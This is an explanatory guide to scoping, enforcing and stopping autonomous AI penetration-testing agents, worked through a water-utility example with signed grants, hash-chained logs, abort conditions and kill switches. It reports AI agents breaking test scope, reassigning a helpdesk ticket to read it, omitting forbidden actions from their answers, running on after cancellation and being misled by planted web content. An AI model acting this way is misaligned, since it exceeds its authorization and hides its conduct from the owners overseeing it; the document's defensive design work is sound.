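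Retesting on the replica can be quick if the owner has kept the replica up to date. Suppose the agent has tested the utility's office network every month since January, and in June the vendor replaces the model. The utility repeats the 30 runs on the replica over a weekend. In two of them, the new version attacks the copy of the payment website, which belongs to the outside host and is off limits. The utility cancels the June test and reports the problem to the vendor. The five clean tests from January to May don't count in the new version's favor, because the old model ran them.

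## What should the scope say, and how is it enforced?

The scope for an AI agent should list what the agent may do and forbid everything else. It should also be precise enough for software outside the model to check each action before the agent takes it.

### What the scope covers

The safest scope lists targets as individual machines, because a range that covers the example utility's whole buffer network would include the pump vendor's device. A wildcard that permits every machine under a company's domain is also risky, because it permits machines that the company adds later. OWASP requires even basic platforms to handle wildcards and to keep a hard deny list that protects critical machines.

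For each target, the scope should name the permitted actions, such as opening a login page or listing files. SecureLayer7, a testing company, tells industrial clients that it starts by only reading data and won't write to a programmable logic controller (PLC) without their sign-off. The same division is sensible for an agent, provided the read-only limit doesn't depend on the agent choosing to obey it.

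The scope should limit both the rate of traffic and the total. An agent that sends one request every five seconds can still send 4,320 in a six-hour session. The limits should apply to all sub-agents combined, because eight sub-agents each working at the permitted rate send eight times the permitted traffic.

The rules on credentials should cover the accounts the agent starts with and any passwords it finds. If the agent finds a password for another organization's system, such as the vendor's support server, it should record the password without trying it. Someone must also delete the test accounts when the test ends.

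The scope should limit where data goes as well as how much the agent may read. Anything a hosted model reads goes to the company that runs the model. Sprocket Security's *A safety framework for autonomous offensive security agents* (2026) therefore asks testers to settle, before the test, which provider processes the prompts and where the evidence is stored.

The scope should give a time zone for the permitted hours. If a Texas utility permits testing from 9 a.m. and the harness runs on Coordinated Universal Time, the agent will start at 3 a.m. in winter, when the plant may be almost empty. The scope should also include an expiry date, which ends the permission even if everybody forgets about the agent and makes it less likely that a listed address will be reassigned to another machine while testing is still permitted.

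### Banning a tool does not ban its effect

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Best Practices to Achieve the Benefits of Agentic AI in Pentesting* (2026) recommends a blocklist of destructive commands, including the one that deletes a database table. Such a list stops obvious mistakes, but an agent blocked from using that command can still delete every row in the table or write a short program that erases the database file.

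Industrial protocols have the same problem. A harness that blocks Modbus function code 6 must also block code 16, which writes several registers at once, and code 23, which reads and writes in a single message. Even then, the agent could take over the engineering workstation and change the chlorine set point with the engineers' own software.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) describes a case in which a request to read data changes it. Agents had an ordinary analyst's account on a simulated helpdesk and were asked to check whether it could read a restricted ticket. The scope forbade changing who owned a ticket. Web browsers normally use GET requests to fetch pages and other request types to change data, so a cautious harness might allow only GET. But on this helpdesk, a GET request to one internal page reassigned the ticket. In a run without scope limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried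 to open the ticket and failed, then reassigned it to itself and read it.

The scope should name the forbidden result, such as "no setting on PLC 2 may change", so that the agent and its supervisor know what matters. The harness should allow only a list of actions whose effects somebody has checked. Software often cannot predict whether a command will cause the forbidden result, but it can check whether the command is on the list.

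### Where a limit can sit

| Place | What it can guarantee | What it cannot guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Nothing, though it can express purposes and exceptions | That the agent will obey |
| Harness | That no listed check is skipped for commands it understands | The effect of a program that the agent writes |
| Credentials | That an account has only the rights its owner gave it | That the agent will not find another account or a way past the login |
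| Network | That no traffic crosses a closed connection | That permitted traffic is harmless |
| Equipment | That a controller rejects the changes its protection covers | That the controller will survive a strange message |

Each guarantee assumes that somebody has set up the control correctly.

Caldwell and colleagues, who work at the security company dreadnode, measured how often agents stay within a scope set by the prompt. They built 30 tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking that scope and ran eight models on them. The share of runs without a violation ranged from 34% to 87%, depending on the model. Hacking skill did not predict how often a model stayed within scope. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 81% of the tasks without limits and stayed within scope in 70% of runs with them, while the figures for Sonnet 4.6 were 71% and 34%. The model that stayed within scope most often solved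 only 12% of the tasks without limits, so it may often have been too weak to get far enough to break the scope.

Writing the scope as a formal document instead of a casual message made no reliable difference. These figures probably overstate the problem for a real test, where an agent usually has some permitted way to make progress. The automated judge also flagged too many runs, and a human expert confirmed only 36 of a sample of 50. But the results are a good reason not to rely on careful wording. In 46 runs the agent obtained the secret by a forbidden action and then left it out of its answer, so an owner who read only the answer would have seen no violation.

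A harness can block a command regardless of why the model sent it. Sprocket Security calls this a structural control, as opposed to a behavioral control, which is an instruction in the prompt. It recommends structural controls wherever a wrong action would have severe or irreversible consequences. The company sells testing by agents, and nobody has independently validated its framework across vendors, but the distinction is sound. A harness works best when it gives the agent a few narrow tools, such as one that opens a login page at a listed address. If the agent has a general command line, it can write a program that connects to an address the harness cannot easily determine.

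Owners also need to know which settings a product enforces. XBOW's *Scope configuration* describes domain rules that the product enforces at the network level, blocking every unlisted domain. The product also has a "Priorities" list for areas that should get less attention, but it does not enforce that list. If a client enters PLC 2's web page only there, the agent may still test it. XBOW also warns that if the domain rules block a domain the target needs, for example to log users in, the test may end early with few findings, so a short report can mean that the agent never got in.

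Restricted credentials can enforce much of the agent's scope on a business system, where a read-only account cannot change a customer's bill, but they enforce little of it on a Modbus controller, which has no login.

A firewall around the agent's own computer doesn't limit what the agent can do from the remote access server once the agent has taken over that server, so the block must sit between the server and the control network. An ordinary firewall can't tell Modbus reads from writes, because both use the same port. Some industrial firewalls can, by inspecting the function code. Disconnecting the network cable blocks all traffic.

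The last place to enforce a limit is the controller itself. Many PLCs have a setting that rejects new programs, and some have a physical key switch that no network message can turn. In the run position, the switch typically blocks changes to the program, but it may still let operators, and therefore an agent, change values such as a set point. The switch also has to be in the right position, and at the Saudi petrochemical plant attacked in 2017, the safety controllers' switches were in the program position. Before the test, an engineer should try a forbidden change on a spare controller of the same model, with the same settings, to find out what its protection covers.

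### A signed grant

dos Santos (2026), in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, proposes a way to turn the client's permission into something a harness can check. The client issues a grant, a small file with a digital signature. It identifies the client, the operator, the test and the harness, and lists the permitted machines and the most hazardous action allowed. It also contains a start time, an expiry time and a number meant for use only once.

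The harness may admit an action *a* on a target *t* only if this condition holds:

verify(*A*, *σ*, *K*) ∧ nbf ≤ now ≤ exp ∧ fresh(nonce) ∧ aud(*A*) = self ∧ (*t*, *a*) ⊑ *A* ∧ (*t*, *a*) ⊑ cfg

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failed term is enough to refuse the action. The symbol ⊑ means "is within".

| Term | What the harness checks | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| verify(*A*, *σ*, *K*) | The signature *σ* on the grant *A* is valid under the issuer's key *K* | Somebody adds a target to the file |
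| nbf ≤ now ≤ exp | The time is between the start ("not before") and the expiry | A forgotten agent runs all night |
| fresh(nonce) | The one-time number is new | Somebody reuses an old grant |
| aud(*A*) = self | The grant names this harness | A grant for one harness starts another |
| (*t*, *a*) ⊑ *A* | The grant permits this action on this target | The agent attacks a machine it has discovered |
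| (*t*, *a*) ⊑ cfg | The harness's local settings permit it too | The agent uses a permission that the testers have switched off |

Permission can shrink during a test but cannot grow, because an action has to be within both the grant and the local settings. If a server starts responding slowly, the settings can drop it from the test. Adding a server to the settings has no effect unless the grant already lists it, however good the agent's argument for attacking it.

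The current version uses one secret key both to sign grants and to check them, so a testing firm that holds the key could write its own grant. To prevent this, dos Santos recommends a pair of keys. The client would sign with a private key, and the harness would hold a public key that can only check signatures. Even then, the signature would prove only that the client agreed to the grant. If the utility mistakenly signs a grant that lists the vendor's device, a test of that device can comply with every term and still be unauthorized.

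### A risk score for industrial actions

For industrial equipment, dos Santos adds up five risks:

*r*(eff) = *r*(action) + *c*(asset) + *r*(proto) + *p*(priv) + *b*(radius)

The terms stand for the danger of the action, the importance of the device, the risk of the protocol, the privileges involved and how far the harm could spread. The score is meant to forbid disruptive commands and permit the reads that reveal most weaknesses. dos Santos gives no weights and no limit for the total. An example with invented scores from 1 to 5 shows why those choices matter:

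| Risk | Read the chlorine level from PLC 2 | Write a set point to PLC 2 | Write to a display panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Device | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Protocol | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Privileges | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 10 |

With these scores, no limit on the total can allow the read and block the write to the display panel, because the panel's low importance offsets the danger of writing. An owner who wants no writes needs a separate ban, and can use the score to rank the remaining actions. A device missing from the inventory should get the highest importance score until an engineer identifies it.

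### Six checks and one failure

dos Santos tested the grant on NeuroSploit, an open-source harness that dos Santos also developed and discloses as a competing interest. The six checks ran without a language model:

| Case | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid grant | Accept | Accepted |
| Altered grant | Refuse | Refused |
| Grant signed with the wrong key | Refuse | Refused |
| Expired grant | Refuse | Flagged as expired |
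| Local settings list a machine outside the grant | Drop the machine | Dropped |
| The test's main target is outside the grant | Refuse | Probed the target |

In the last case, the harness applied the grant to its agents' list of permitted machines but did not check the main target when the test began. It gathered information about that target and recorded the start of the test as allowed.

A typing error could trigger this fault. Suppose the utility's grant lists the remote access server at 10.2.0.10, and the tester enters 10.3.0.10 as the main target. The grant is meant to catch that mistake, but this version of the harness would have probed the control network anyway.

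All 312 of the software's automated tests passed on the same version, including 27 on grants and scope, so a vendor's statement that its tests pass is weak evidence. Dos Santos reported the failure in their own software, which makes the other five results more credible, but no one else has repeated them. The checks also covered only part of the paper's list of ways around a scope. One untested method is to write an address in unusual notation. Many programs accept 167968778 as 10.3.0.10, and a filter that compares text would miss it.

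An owner can run similar checks in an afternoon. Sprocket Security recommends testing enforcement against known out-of-scope targets before the agent starts. The utility could put a spare computer at a forbidden address, have the harness try to contact it in several ways, and check whether any message arrives.

### A log that reveals changes

After the test, the owner needs a record that neither the agent nor the testing firm can quietly alter. dos Santos uses a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different code. The harness computes a code for each record from the record itself and the code before it:

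*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, *H* is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. If somebody edits record 40, its code no longer matches, and a checking program can find the first break. The design calls for each record to contain the time, target, action, tool, result, and the decision to allow or refuse the action. NeuroSploit passed tests in which dos Santos altered the log or removed a record.

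Someone who controls the whole log can still edit record 40 and recompute every later code. Deleting the newest records is even easier, because the shorter chain is still consistent. The remedy is to store codes where the testers can't change them, which dos Santos calls anchoring. The tested version did not have it. At the utility, the harness could send its latest code to the control team's computer every minute, so the testing firm could rewrite no more than the last minute of the log without detection.

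OWASP requires even basic platforms to use hash chains for the log, but requires only more advanced ones to isolate the log from the agent. A buyer of a basic platform should therefore ask where the log is kept. The log also covers only what passes through the harness, so if the agent leaves a program running on a server, that program can send messages that aren't logged. The utility should keep its own copy of the network traffic for this reason.

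### Ambiguous targets and new discoveries

Even experts disagree about what a scope permits. Five human reviewers marked out-of-scope actions in 100 runs of the tasks that Caldwell and colleagues built. For 32 of those runs, the reviewers did not all agree on whether the scope had been broken.

*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026), a second paper by the developer of NeuroSploit, proposes a small classifier that estimates the probability that a discovered machine is in scope. In its example, the scope covers all of a company's subdomains except "staging", and the agent finds "internal-staging". The classifier might return a probability of 0.55, and the harness would send the question to a person.

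This is an illustration, and dos Santos has not tested it. Its main problem is that confident answers can still be wrong. Suppose the harness automatically admits machines that score 0.9, and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, so one in ten of them is out of scope. If the agent finds ten such machines and the errors are independent, the chance of attacking at least one out-of-scope machine is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

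The classifier would be safer if it could only narrow the scope. In the example, a literal reading permits "internal-staging", but the owner probably meant to exclude it. A low score could make the harness stop and ask before touching a machine the written rule permits, but a high score should never add a machine to the scope if the rule leaves it out.

The person who answers must have the authority to extend the scope. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues, a tester without that authority picked a forbidden network from the agent's menu. At the utility, the agent should send the question to the manager who signed the grant, and should not contact the machine while it waits for an answer.

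Products differ in how their agents treat machines they discover. XBOW proposes rules that let its agents visit newly found domains but not attack them, and the client reviews those rules before the test. Sprocket Security's framework has the agent record out-of-scope discoveries without testing them. Visiting an unknown website is usually harmless, but connecting to an unknown controller can make it stop working, so an agent near control equipment should only record the addresses of machines it discovers.

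### Targets that mislead the agent

A target can also return false information, either to confuse an intruder or because it is faulty. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this in 450 runs, using five models and a practice web shop. In some runs, the agent broke in by typing database commands into the login form, a technique called SQL injection. The researchers then replaced the shop's reply with a message that the password was wrong, so the agent could not see that the attack had worked.

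When agents received one kind of false reply, the share of runs that ended with a properly supported SQL injection finding fell from 44% to zero. The agents also took a median of 14 more actions than in matching runs with honest replies, and nine more of their actions were repeats. Doubling the time limit in a smaller set of runs did not help. Two other kinds of false reply did less damage because the agents could often recover the evidence another way.

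On a live system, the extra traffic matters as much as the missed finding. An agent that gets a confusing response from an old controller may keep retrying, and each attempt could hang the device. A rate limit does not prevent this, so the scope should also limit how many times the agent may repeat an action. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 40 tool calls in each SQL injection run, and without that limit the agent might have continued longer.

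False content can also draw an agent out of scope. A web page might contain a false notice that a server has moved to an address on the control network, or a fake message from the control team. OWASP requires even basic platforms to reject such claims of authority and to have a policy on following redirects. A signed grant helps because text on a web page cannot change it. The text can still influence which permitted action the agent takes next, as dos Santos acknowledges.

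### A scope for the example utility

Suppose the utility wants to know what an intruder could do in the buffer network with a billing clerk's account. The manager signs a grant with these rules:

| Dimension | Rule |
|---|---|
| Targets | The remote access server at 10.2.0.10 and the server with copies of plant readings at 10.2.0.20 |
| Never contact | The vendor's device at 10.2.0.40, the control network and the payment website |
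| Actions | Open login pages, log in, list files and view plant readings; no change to any setting, account, file or program |
| Traffic | One request every five seconds for all sub-agents together; 500 in total; no request more than three times |
| Credentials | A test account with a clerk's rights, and one try of each server's default password; record other passwords but do not use them |
| Data | Up to 100 plant readings; no customer records |
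| Hours | Tuesday, 10 a.m. to 3 p.m., the plant's local time |
| Expiry | Tuesday, 3 p.m. |
| Discovered systems | Record the address, make no contact and notify the manager |

The prompt contains all of these rules in plain language, and the harness checks every request against them. A firewall lets the agent's computer reach only the two listed servers. Engineers unplug both servers from the control network, so the second one displays the morning's readings. They also turn the key switches on the PLCs to the run position. At 3 p.m. the staff delete the test account.

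### Three requests

At 10:20 the agent, logged in to the readings server with the clerk's account, asks to view the latest chlorine readings. The grant is valid, the request falls within the permitted hours, and both the grant and the local settings permit this action on this server. The harness sends the request and records it. The agent has proved that a clerk can see plant data, and it has sent nothing to PLC 2.

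At 10:41 the agent finds a page on the same server that lets operators change the chlorine set point. Opening the page's address with a new number at the end changes the set point. The agent asks to open it with the value 1.2 to prove that an intruder could control the dosing. The server is a permitted target and the request is a GET, so a filter that checked only those two things would let it through. The harness blocks the request because the grant's list of actions does not include opening that page. The agent can report the page, and engineers can test it later with a spare PLC.

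If the harness had failed, the unplugged cable would have stopped the new value from reaching PLC 2, but perhaps only temporarily. Some servers store a command they can't deliver and send it when the connection returns. Engineers should check for stored commands before they reconnect the cable.

At 11:05 the agent reads a settings file and finds the address 10.2.0.57, which is not in the utility's inventory. The address is in the buffer network, so the agent concludes that the machine belongs to the utility and asks to scan it. The grant does not list the address, so the harness refuses the request, records the address and notifies the manager, while the agent continues with the two permitted servers.

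An engineer follows the cable and finds a small computer that the neighboring utility installed to monitor the shared valve. The manager alone can't authorize a test of it, so the agent leaves it untouched and the manager phones the neighbor. If the computer had belonged to the manager's own utility, the manager could have signed a new grant that included it.

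## What should stop a test, and what follows?

The rules of engagement should list measurable events that end a test, and both software and people should be able to stop the test when one occurs. Stopping the agent is only the start of the response, because a controller it has hung stays hung, and any accounts and programs it created remain on the network.

### Abort conditions

An abort condition is an event, defined before the test, that requires the testers to stop. "Stop if the plant behaves oddly" is a poor condition because an operator and a tester can spend several minutes arguing about whether a slow screen is odd. The numbers in this table are proposals for the example water utility.

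| What to watch | Trigger | Who or what may stop the test |
|---|---|---|
| Physical process | For ten seconds, chlorine outside 0.8 to 1.2 milligrams per liter or pressure below 40 psi, on gauges independent of the PLCs | An automatic cutoff; any operator |
| Devices | A PLC restarts, misses two regular updates or takes twice as long as usual to respond | Monitoring software; any engineer |
| The agent's conduct | A message reaches an unlisted address, or the harness refuses three requests within an hour | The harness; the supervisor |
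| People | An operator says stop, or the supervisor fails to confirm being present | Any operator; the harness |
| Outside events | A storm warning, a burst main, a large fire or a suspected intrusion | The operator on duty; the control team |

A refused request is less serious than a message that gets out, since a refusal means the harness is working. But three refusals in an hour suggest the agent is looking for a way around it. Sprocket Security also has the agent pause automatically when it gains an unexpected level of access or finds a possible data breach.

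A power company could stop a test when the grid's frequency stays outside 59.95 to 60.05 hertz for ten seconds. The agent would probably not be the cause, since one substation rarely moves the frequency of a large grid, but a mistake could do more harm when the grid is already under strain. A bank could stop a test when more than 1% of payments fail for a minute, or when two ledgers that should match do not.

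OWASP's *Safety Controls*, a guide to meeting its standard for autonomous testing, suggests checking critical systems every 30 seconds and ending the test after five failed checks in a row, or when errors exceed 10% for a minute. These values suit web servers better than controllers, because the agent could keep working for the two minutes between the first failed check and the fifth. The check may also be a ping, the kind of message that set off the robotic arm in Duggan's account. On a control network, watching for the updates that the PLCs already send is safer.

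OWASP's standard requires even basic platforms to have a kill switch and to halt when health checks fail. Only more advanced platforms must also have an outside watchdog and a way to reverse the agent's changes, so a buyer should ask about both. Astra Security, which sells such tests, co-leads the standard, according to the company's *How to Evaluate Autonomous Penetration Testing Security Vendors in 2026* (2026).

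### Who may give the order

In the EU's tests of banks, the control team's leader has the power to suspend a test. At a waterworks, anyone who sees a problem should be able to stop the test, including the most junior operator on the night shift. Failing to stop could put too much chlorine in the water, which is far worse than losing an hour of testing to an unnecessary stop.

That openness creates a risk of impersonation. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. It concludes that a stop has to rest on controls the agent cannot alter or get around. The stop button should therefore act on the harness and the firewall instead of sending the agent a message, and it should only stop the test. Deleting files, transferring access and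 restarting need a separate order from someone with a verified identity.

### Four ways to stop an agent

| Method | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | The model stops choosing commands | Programs that it started on other machines keep running |
| Revoke its credentials | Its accounts stop working for new logins | Open sessions may continue; the agent may have found another password; Modbus has no login |
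| Cut the network path | No message crosses the cut | A program on the far side keeps running; staff may lose access too |
| Let its permission lapse | The harness stops unless someone renews the permission | A supervisor may renew it without looking; work already handed to a server continues |

Pressing cancel may not stop everything an agent is doing. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used agent frameworks, the kits developers use to build harnesses. None reliably prevented all further actions after someone had apparently stopped the run. Some tools, for example, kept running in the background after the framework had reported a cancellation.

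*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why combining several revocation methods can still fail. Suppose the agent logs in to the utility's remote access server at 2:30 p.m. and schedules a scan for 3:00. At 2:50 the supervisor cancels the test, revokes the password and ends the process. All three steps succeed, but the scan still starts at 3:00 because the server has already accepted the job and does not check the password again.

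Zhu and Wang propose adding a check at the point where an action takes effect. In their tests, three runs without the check let a scheduled action through after the stop, while the runs with it blocked the action. These were small simulations without real outside services, so they show that the failure can happen but not how often. At the utility, a firewall between the remote access server and the control network could provide this check by rejecting all traffic from that server once the test has stopped.

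A permission that expires unless renewed is the only way to stop the agent when nobody acts. Suppose the supervisor must press a key every 30 seconds to renew the harness's permission. If the supervisor faints or the connection fails, the agent stops within 30 seconds. By comparison, the watchdog in OWASP's guide sends an alert only after five minutes without contact. But pressing a key every 30 seconds soon becomes a habit, so a renewal is poor evidence that the supervisor is watching the pumps.

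In an emergency, the utility should first cut the agent's path at the point nearest the controllers, leaving the operators' own screens connected. The harness then refuses new commands, staff revoke the agent's accounts, and finally the agent's process saves a record of unfinished work and ends. An engineer should also watch a copy of the network traffic for messages from the agent's computer and every machine it entered. Zhu and Wang classify a stop as "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and they never count a timeout as success. The utility should likewise treat silence from an unreachable agent as a possible failure to stop.

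### Several agents at once

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent while its sub-agents keep running unseen. The stop signal should pass down to every sub-agent, but a crashed supervisor cannot relay it.

rashim27us (2026), in *docs*, a contribution to OWASP's standard, sets out nine tests for this situation. In one, the tester silences the agent that directs the others and checks whether a stop sent through an independent channel still reaches them. The contribution describes procedures and gives no results for any product, so a buyer should ask the vendor to run them.

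Having more than one stop control can also confuse people. Escape's *Guardrails for AI Pentesting* describes a product in which cancelling one test leaves the others running. A separate switch for the whole organization cancels every test and prevents new ones, including those already scheduled. A supervisor who sees the water pressure fall may not know which of three tests is causing it, and should use the organization-wide switch.

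Stopping everything can be excessive. Zhu and Wang describe a shared worker program that also does legitimate work for someone else, and their method lets that work continue under its own permission. During a chlorine alarm, though, the utility shouldn't spend time separating the test from other work. Before the test, it should find out whether anything the plant needs runs on the same software and, if so, move it elsewhere.

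Sprocket Security recommends testing the kill switch before every penetration test. The utility could press the switch while all the agents are sending harmless requests to a spare computer, then count the requests that still arrive.

### 205 more commands

Even a switch that works perfectly takes effect late. If an agent sends *r* commands per second, the number it sends between the start of the trouble and the cutoff is

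*N* = *r* × (*t*detect + *t*decide + *t*disconnect)

Suppose an agent sends 5 commands a second. The operators need 10 seconds to detect a problem, 30 to decide what to do and 1 to disconnect the agent. In that time, it sends 5 × (10 + 30 + 1) = 205 more commands.

| Arrangement | Commands per second | Total delay | Further commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent; a person decides | 5 | 41 seconds | 205 |
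| One agent; software decides at once | 5 | 11 seconds | 55 |
| Eight sub-agents at that speed; a person decides | 40 | 41 seconds | 1,640 |
| One agent limited to one command every five seconds; a person decides | 0.2 | 41 seconds | About 8 |

Ten seconds is an optimistic estimate for detecting a change in water quality. If the pipe between the dosing pump and the chlorine gauge holds 10 cubic meters and the flow is 400 cubic meters an hour, the water takes 90 seconds to reach the gauge. If deciding and disconnecting still take 31 seconds, the agent sends 605 commands before it is disconnected.

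Running the test more slowly and adding an automatic cutoff both help, but neither can stop a harmful command that has already reached its target. A single write can open a breaker, and a single message can stop an old PLC, so the harness has to check hazardous actions before it sends them. Abort conditions are useful against harm that builds up, such as a server slowing down under repeated requests.

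Khan built a gate outside the agent that checked every action in advance. It blocked all the failures found in the six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. This result depends on the agent having no other route to the target.

### Stopping halfway

Stopping a test abruptly can itself leave a device in a dangerous state. Some PLCs store a large number in two registers and calculate it by multiplying the first register by 65,536 and adding the second. To raise a limit from 65,535 liters to 65,536, a program changes the first register from 0 to 1 and then the second from 65,535 to 0. If the connection drops between those two writes, the PLC holds a limit of 131,071 liters, almost twice the intended one. An interrupted firmware update can be worse, because the device may not start again.

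An agent should not write to a live controller at all, but on the office network it might disable a security program to test a server and lose its connection before turning the program back on.

The test plan should therefore mark safe stopping points, when no operation is in progress and every target is in a known state. At the utility, one such point is after the agent has logged out of one server and before it logs in to the next. If a storm is approaching or a phone call goes unanswered, the agent has time to reach a safe point before stopping. If a chlorine alarm sounds, the cutoff should act immediately, and the harness should record the last command and whether a reply arrived. Somebody has to check the target if no reply arrived, because the command may or may not have taken effect.

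OWASP's guide allows up to five seconds for new actions to stop, and up to 60 seconds for requests in progress to finish and all connections to close. That is reasonable for a web application, but too slow for an agent that may be disrupting a controller. On any live system, the agent should not begin an operation that takes longer than the stop allows unless a person is ready to finish or reverse it.

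### Getting the process back

In the earlier example, the dosing pump would have kept running and chlorine would have built up in the pipe even if an engineer had disconnected the agent within a minute of the scan that hung PLC 2.

An operator has to switch the dosing pump to manual, measure the chlorine by hand and turn the pump off whenever the main pumps stop. Engineers can then restart PLC 2 and compare its program and set points with a copy saved before the test. They should do this while the dosing pump is still on manual, because a restarted PLC may load an old set point from its permanent memory.

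Other sectors need different repairs. On a power grid, closing a breaker between two sections whose currents are out of step can damage equipment, so the control center has to decide when to reconnect them. A bank usually corrects a false payment with a new entry that reverses it. In a draft guide for manufacturers, NIST (2026) recommends a recovery plan in addition to defenses, because defenses cannot eliminate every risk. For a test, the plan should be ready before the agent starts and should name the people who will carry it out.

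### Removing what the agent left

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs tests of financial institutions, has the most detailed list of clean-up duties. Testers must shut down the channels they used to control machines remotely and remove backdoors and other malware. They must also tell the institution which accounts they compromised, and securely delete the passwords and keys they obtained. The regulation also covers backups. If the utility backs up a server on Tuesday night and the testers remove their tools on Wednesday, restoring that backup later would bring the tools back. The utility should therefore label any backup made during the test.

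OWASP's guide recommends recording the state of each item before and after the agent changes it, and warns that scripts for undoing changes can fail silently. It also recommends comparing files, settings and user accounts with a baseline recorded before the test. The comparison can reveal a change that the harness never logged, such as an account created by a program the agent left on a server.

An emergency stop complicates cleanup because the agent can't do it once its accounts are revoked. The utility needs a separate administrator account for the person who cleans up instead. It should also change every password the agent read, even those it never used, because they may remain in a log or with the model provider.

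### Conditions for restarting

A test should never restart just because the alarm has cleared. At the example utility, the manager who signed the original permission would need to confirm that:

- Engineers know what caused the stop and have corrected it.
- The process has run normally for an hour, according to the independent gauges.
- Staff have reversed or accounted for every change the agent made.
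- The operator on duty agrees and can still run the plant by hand.

If nobody can explain the stop, the agent goes back to the replica. Otherwise, it should start a new run at a lower speed rather than resume the old one. Khan found that in one framework design, resuming a run repeats actions taken before the pause. This is harmless for some actions, such as creating a test account, but it could send the same payment twice.

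### Test or real intrusion?

A real attacker could go unnoticed among the alarms a test sets off. Cobalt's *Red Team Rules of Engagement (RoE)* therefore recommends that the client appoint a senior trusted agent, like those in CISA's exercise, to tell test activity from a genuine threat and halt the test if necessary. Defenders give this person the time, source and target of a suspicious event to check against the harness's log. A matching source address alone is not enough, because an intruder may have taken over the AI agent's computer.

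Suppose the utility's AI agent has permission to test two servers in the buffer network. At 11:20 an operator sees repeated login attempts on the pump vendor's device, which is off limits. The trusted agent finds no such attempts in the log and stops the test at 11:22, but the attempts are still continuing at 11:23. Either an intruder is on the network or the AI agent has left something running. In either case, the staff disconnect the source, preserve the evidence and warn the vendor. They should treat the attempts as a real attack until they know the cause.

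For covert tests of banks, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025) tells the control team to let defenders respond as they would to a real attack, unless the response would harm the business or draw in outsiders. For example, if defenders shut down critical servers or file a police report, the team's leader should pause the test and reveal as little as possible. The EU regulation requires the control team to assess the harm that defenders, as well as testers, could do.

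Operators on a control network should report every alarm during a test, even if they know about the test. The trusted agent should answer each report within a time fixed in the rules, perhaps two minutes, and the test stops if no answer comes by then.

### Telling the people affected

If the agent reaches an outside system, the system's owner needs to know quickly. The owner may need to change passwords or check equipment, and may otherwise not learn of the access for months, as happened to Australia's government after the Medicare breach. The rules of engagement should set a limit, in hours, for notifying the owner. A first call within one hour is a reasonable target, even if the facts are incomplete. The caller should give the times, addresses and accounts involved, and any change the agent made.

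| What happened | Whom to tell |
|---|---|
| The agent entered the pump vendor's device | The vendor, and other utilities if the device connects to them |
| The shared valve moved | The neighboring utility's operators, immediately |
| Unsafe water may have left the plant | Customers, the health authority and the water regulator |
| The agent read customers' personal records | The utility's lawyer, who decides which authorities and customers to notify |
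| A real intruder appeared | The police or the national cybersecurity agency |

Legal deadlines for reporting an incident can be short. Under US rules, a water system must warn customers of an acute health risk within 24 hours, and under EU law an organization generally has 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authorities. The utility and the testing firm should agree in advance who gives each notice. Otherwise each may wait for the other, or the firm may stay silent to protect its reputation.

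### Protecting the report

The final report explains how to get from a billing clerk's computer to the town's chlorine controls. Under the EU regulation, sensitive information includes anything someone could readily use to attack the institution, and the authorities can ask for reports that leave it out. The utility could similarly divide its report, giving the board the risks, costs and deadlines it needs, and the engineers the addresses and the steps of each attack. Both parts could leave out working passwords, since neither group needs them.

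Sprocket Security keeps raw evidence in an encrypted archive, separate from the report, and removes passwords and personal data from the client's copy. Email is a poor way to deliver the archive or the report, since CISA's red team could read every mailbox at the water utility it tested. A public utility should also ask its lawyer which parts of the report it would have to release under public records law.

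The model provider may also hold a copy of the findings, so before the test the contract should state how long the provider keeps them, who can read them and whether it can train on them. Data belonging to outsiders needs its own rule. The vendor's device might contain passwords for a dozen other waterworks, and Sprocket Security points out that OWASP's standard has no requirement for such material. The testers should tell the vendor that the passwords were exposed and then delete their copies.

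Deleting a test's records can conflict with the need for evidence. OWASP's guide gives 90 days as an example of how long to keep them, in storage that nobody can alter. That may be too short if customers have fallen ill and the utility, the testing firm and their insurers disagree about the cause. The utility should keep the command log until any such dispute is settled, but it can replace each password in the log with a label as soon as staff have changed that password.

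The utility also has to share some findings with outsiders. If the agent discovers a new flaw in PLC 2, every other plant with that model has it too. The utility should report the flaw privately to the manufacturer, leaving out its own addresses and network diagram, and agree with the manufacturer on a date for warning other owners.

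## Which actions need human approval, and does approval work?

A person should approve any test action that could interrupt a service, change a system or send sensitive data elsewhere. But people who answer many requests soon stop reading them closely. Approval protects a live system only if requests are few, clear and sent to someone who understands the risk.

### Four decisions and who should make them

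| Decision | What the person has to judge | Who is competent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the test | Whether the information is worth the risk to the service | The executive who owns the risk |
| Approve a move to a more sensitive network | Whether the plant could cope with a mistake today | The plant operator on shift |
| Approve a single hazardous action | What the command will do, and to what | The test leader, joined by the operator if the plant could be affected |
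| Accept the result | Whether the evidence is sound, and what to fix | The test leader for the evidence; the executive for the repairs |

At the example utility, the manager can weigh a test against the possible harm to customers, and the manager's signature also gives the utility's legal consent. But the manager may not know that a main pump is out for repair this afternoon. The operator on shift does, and can keep the agent out of the buffer network today even though the manager has approved the test.

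The test leader works for the security company and knows what a command does to a server, but also has a reason to want more findings. If an action could affect the plant, its operator should also have to approve it.

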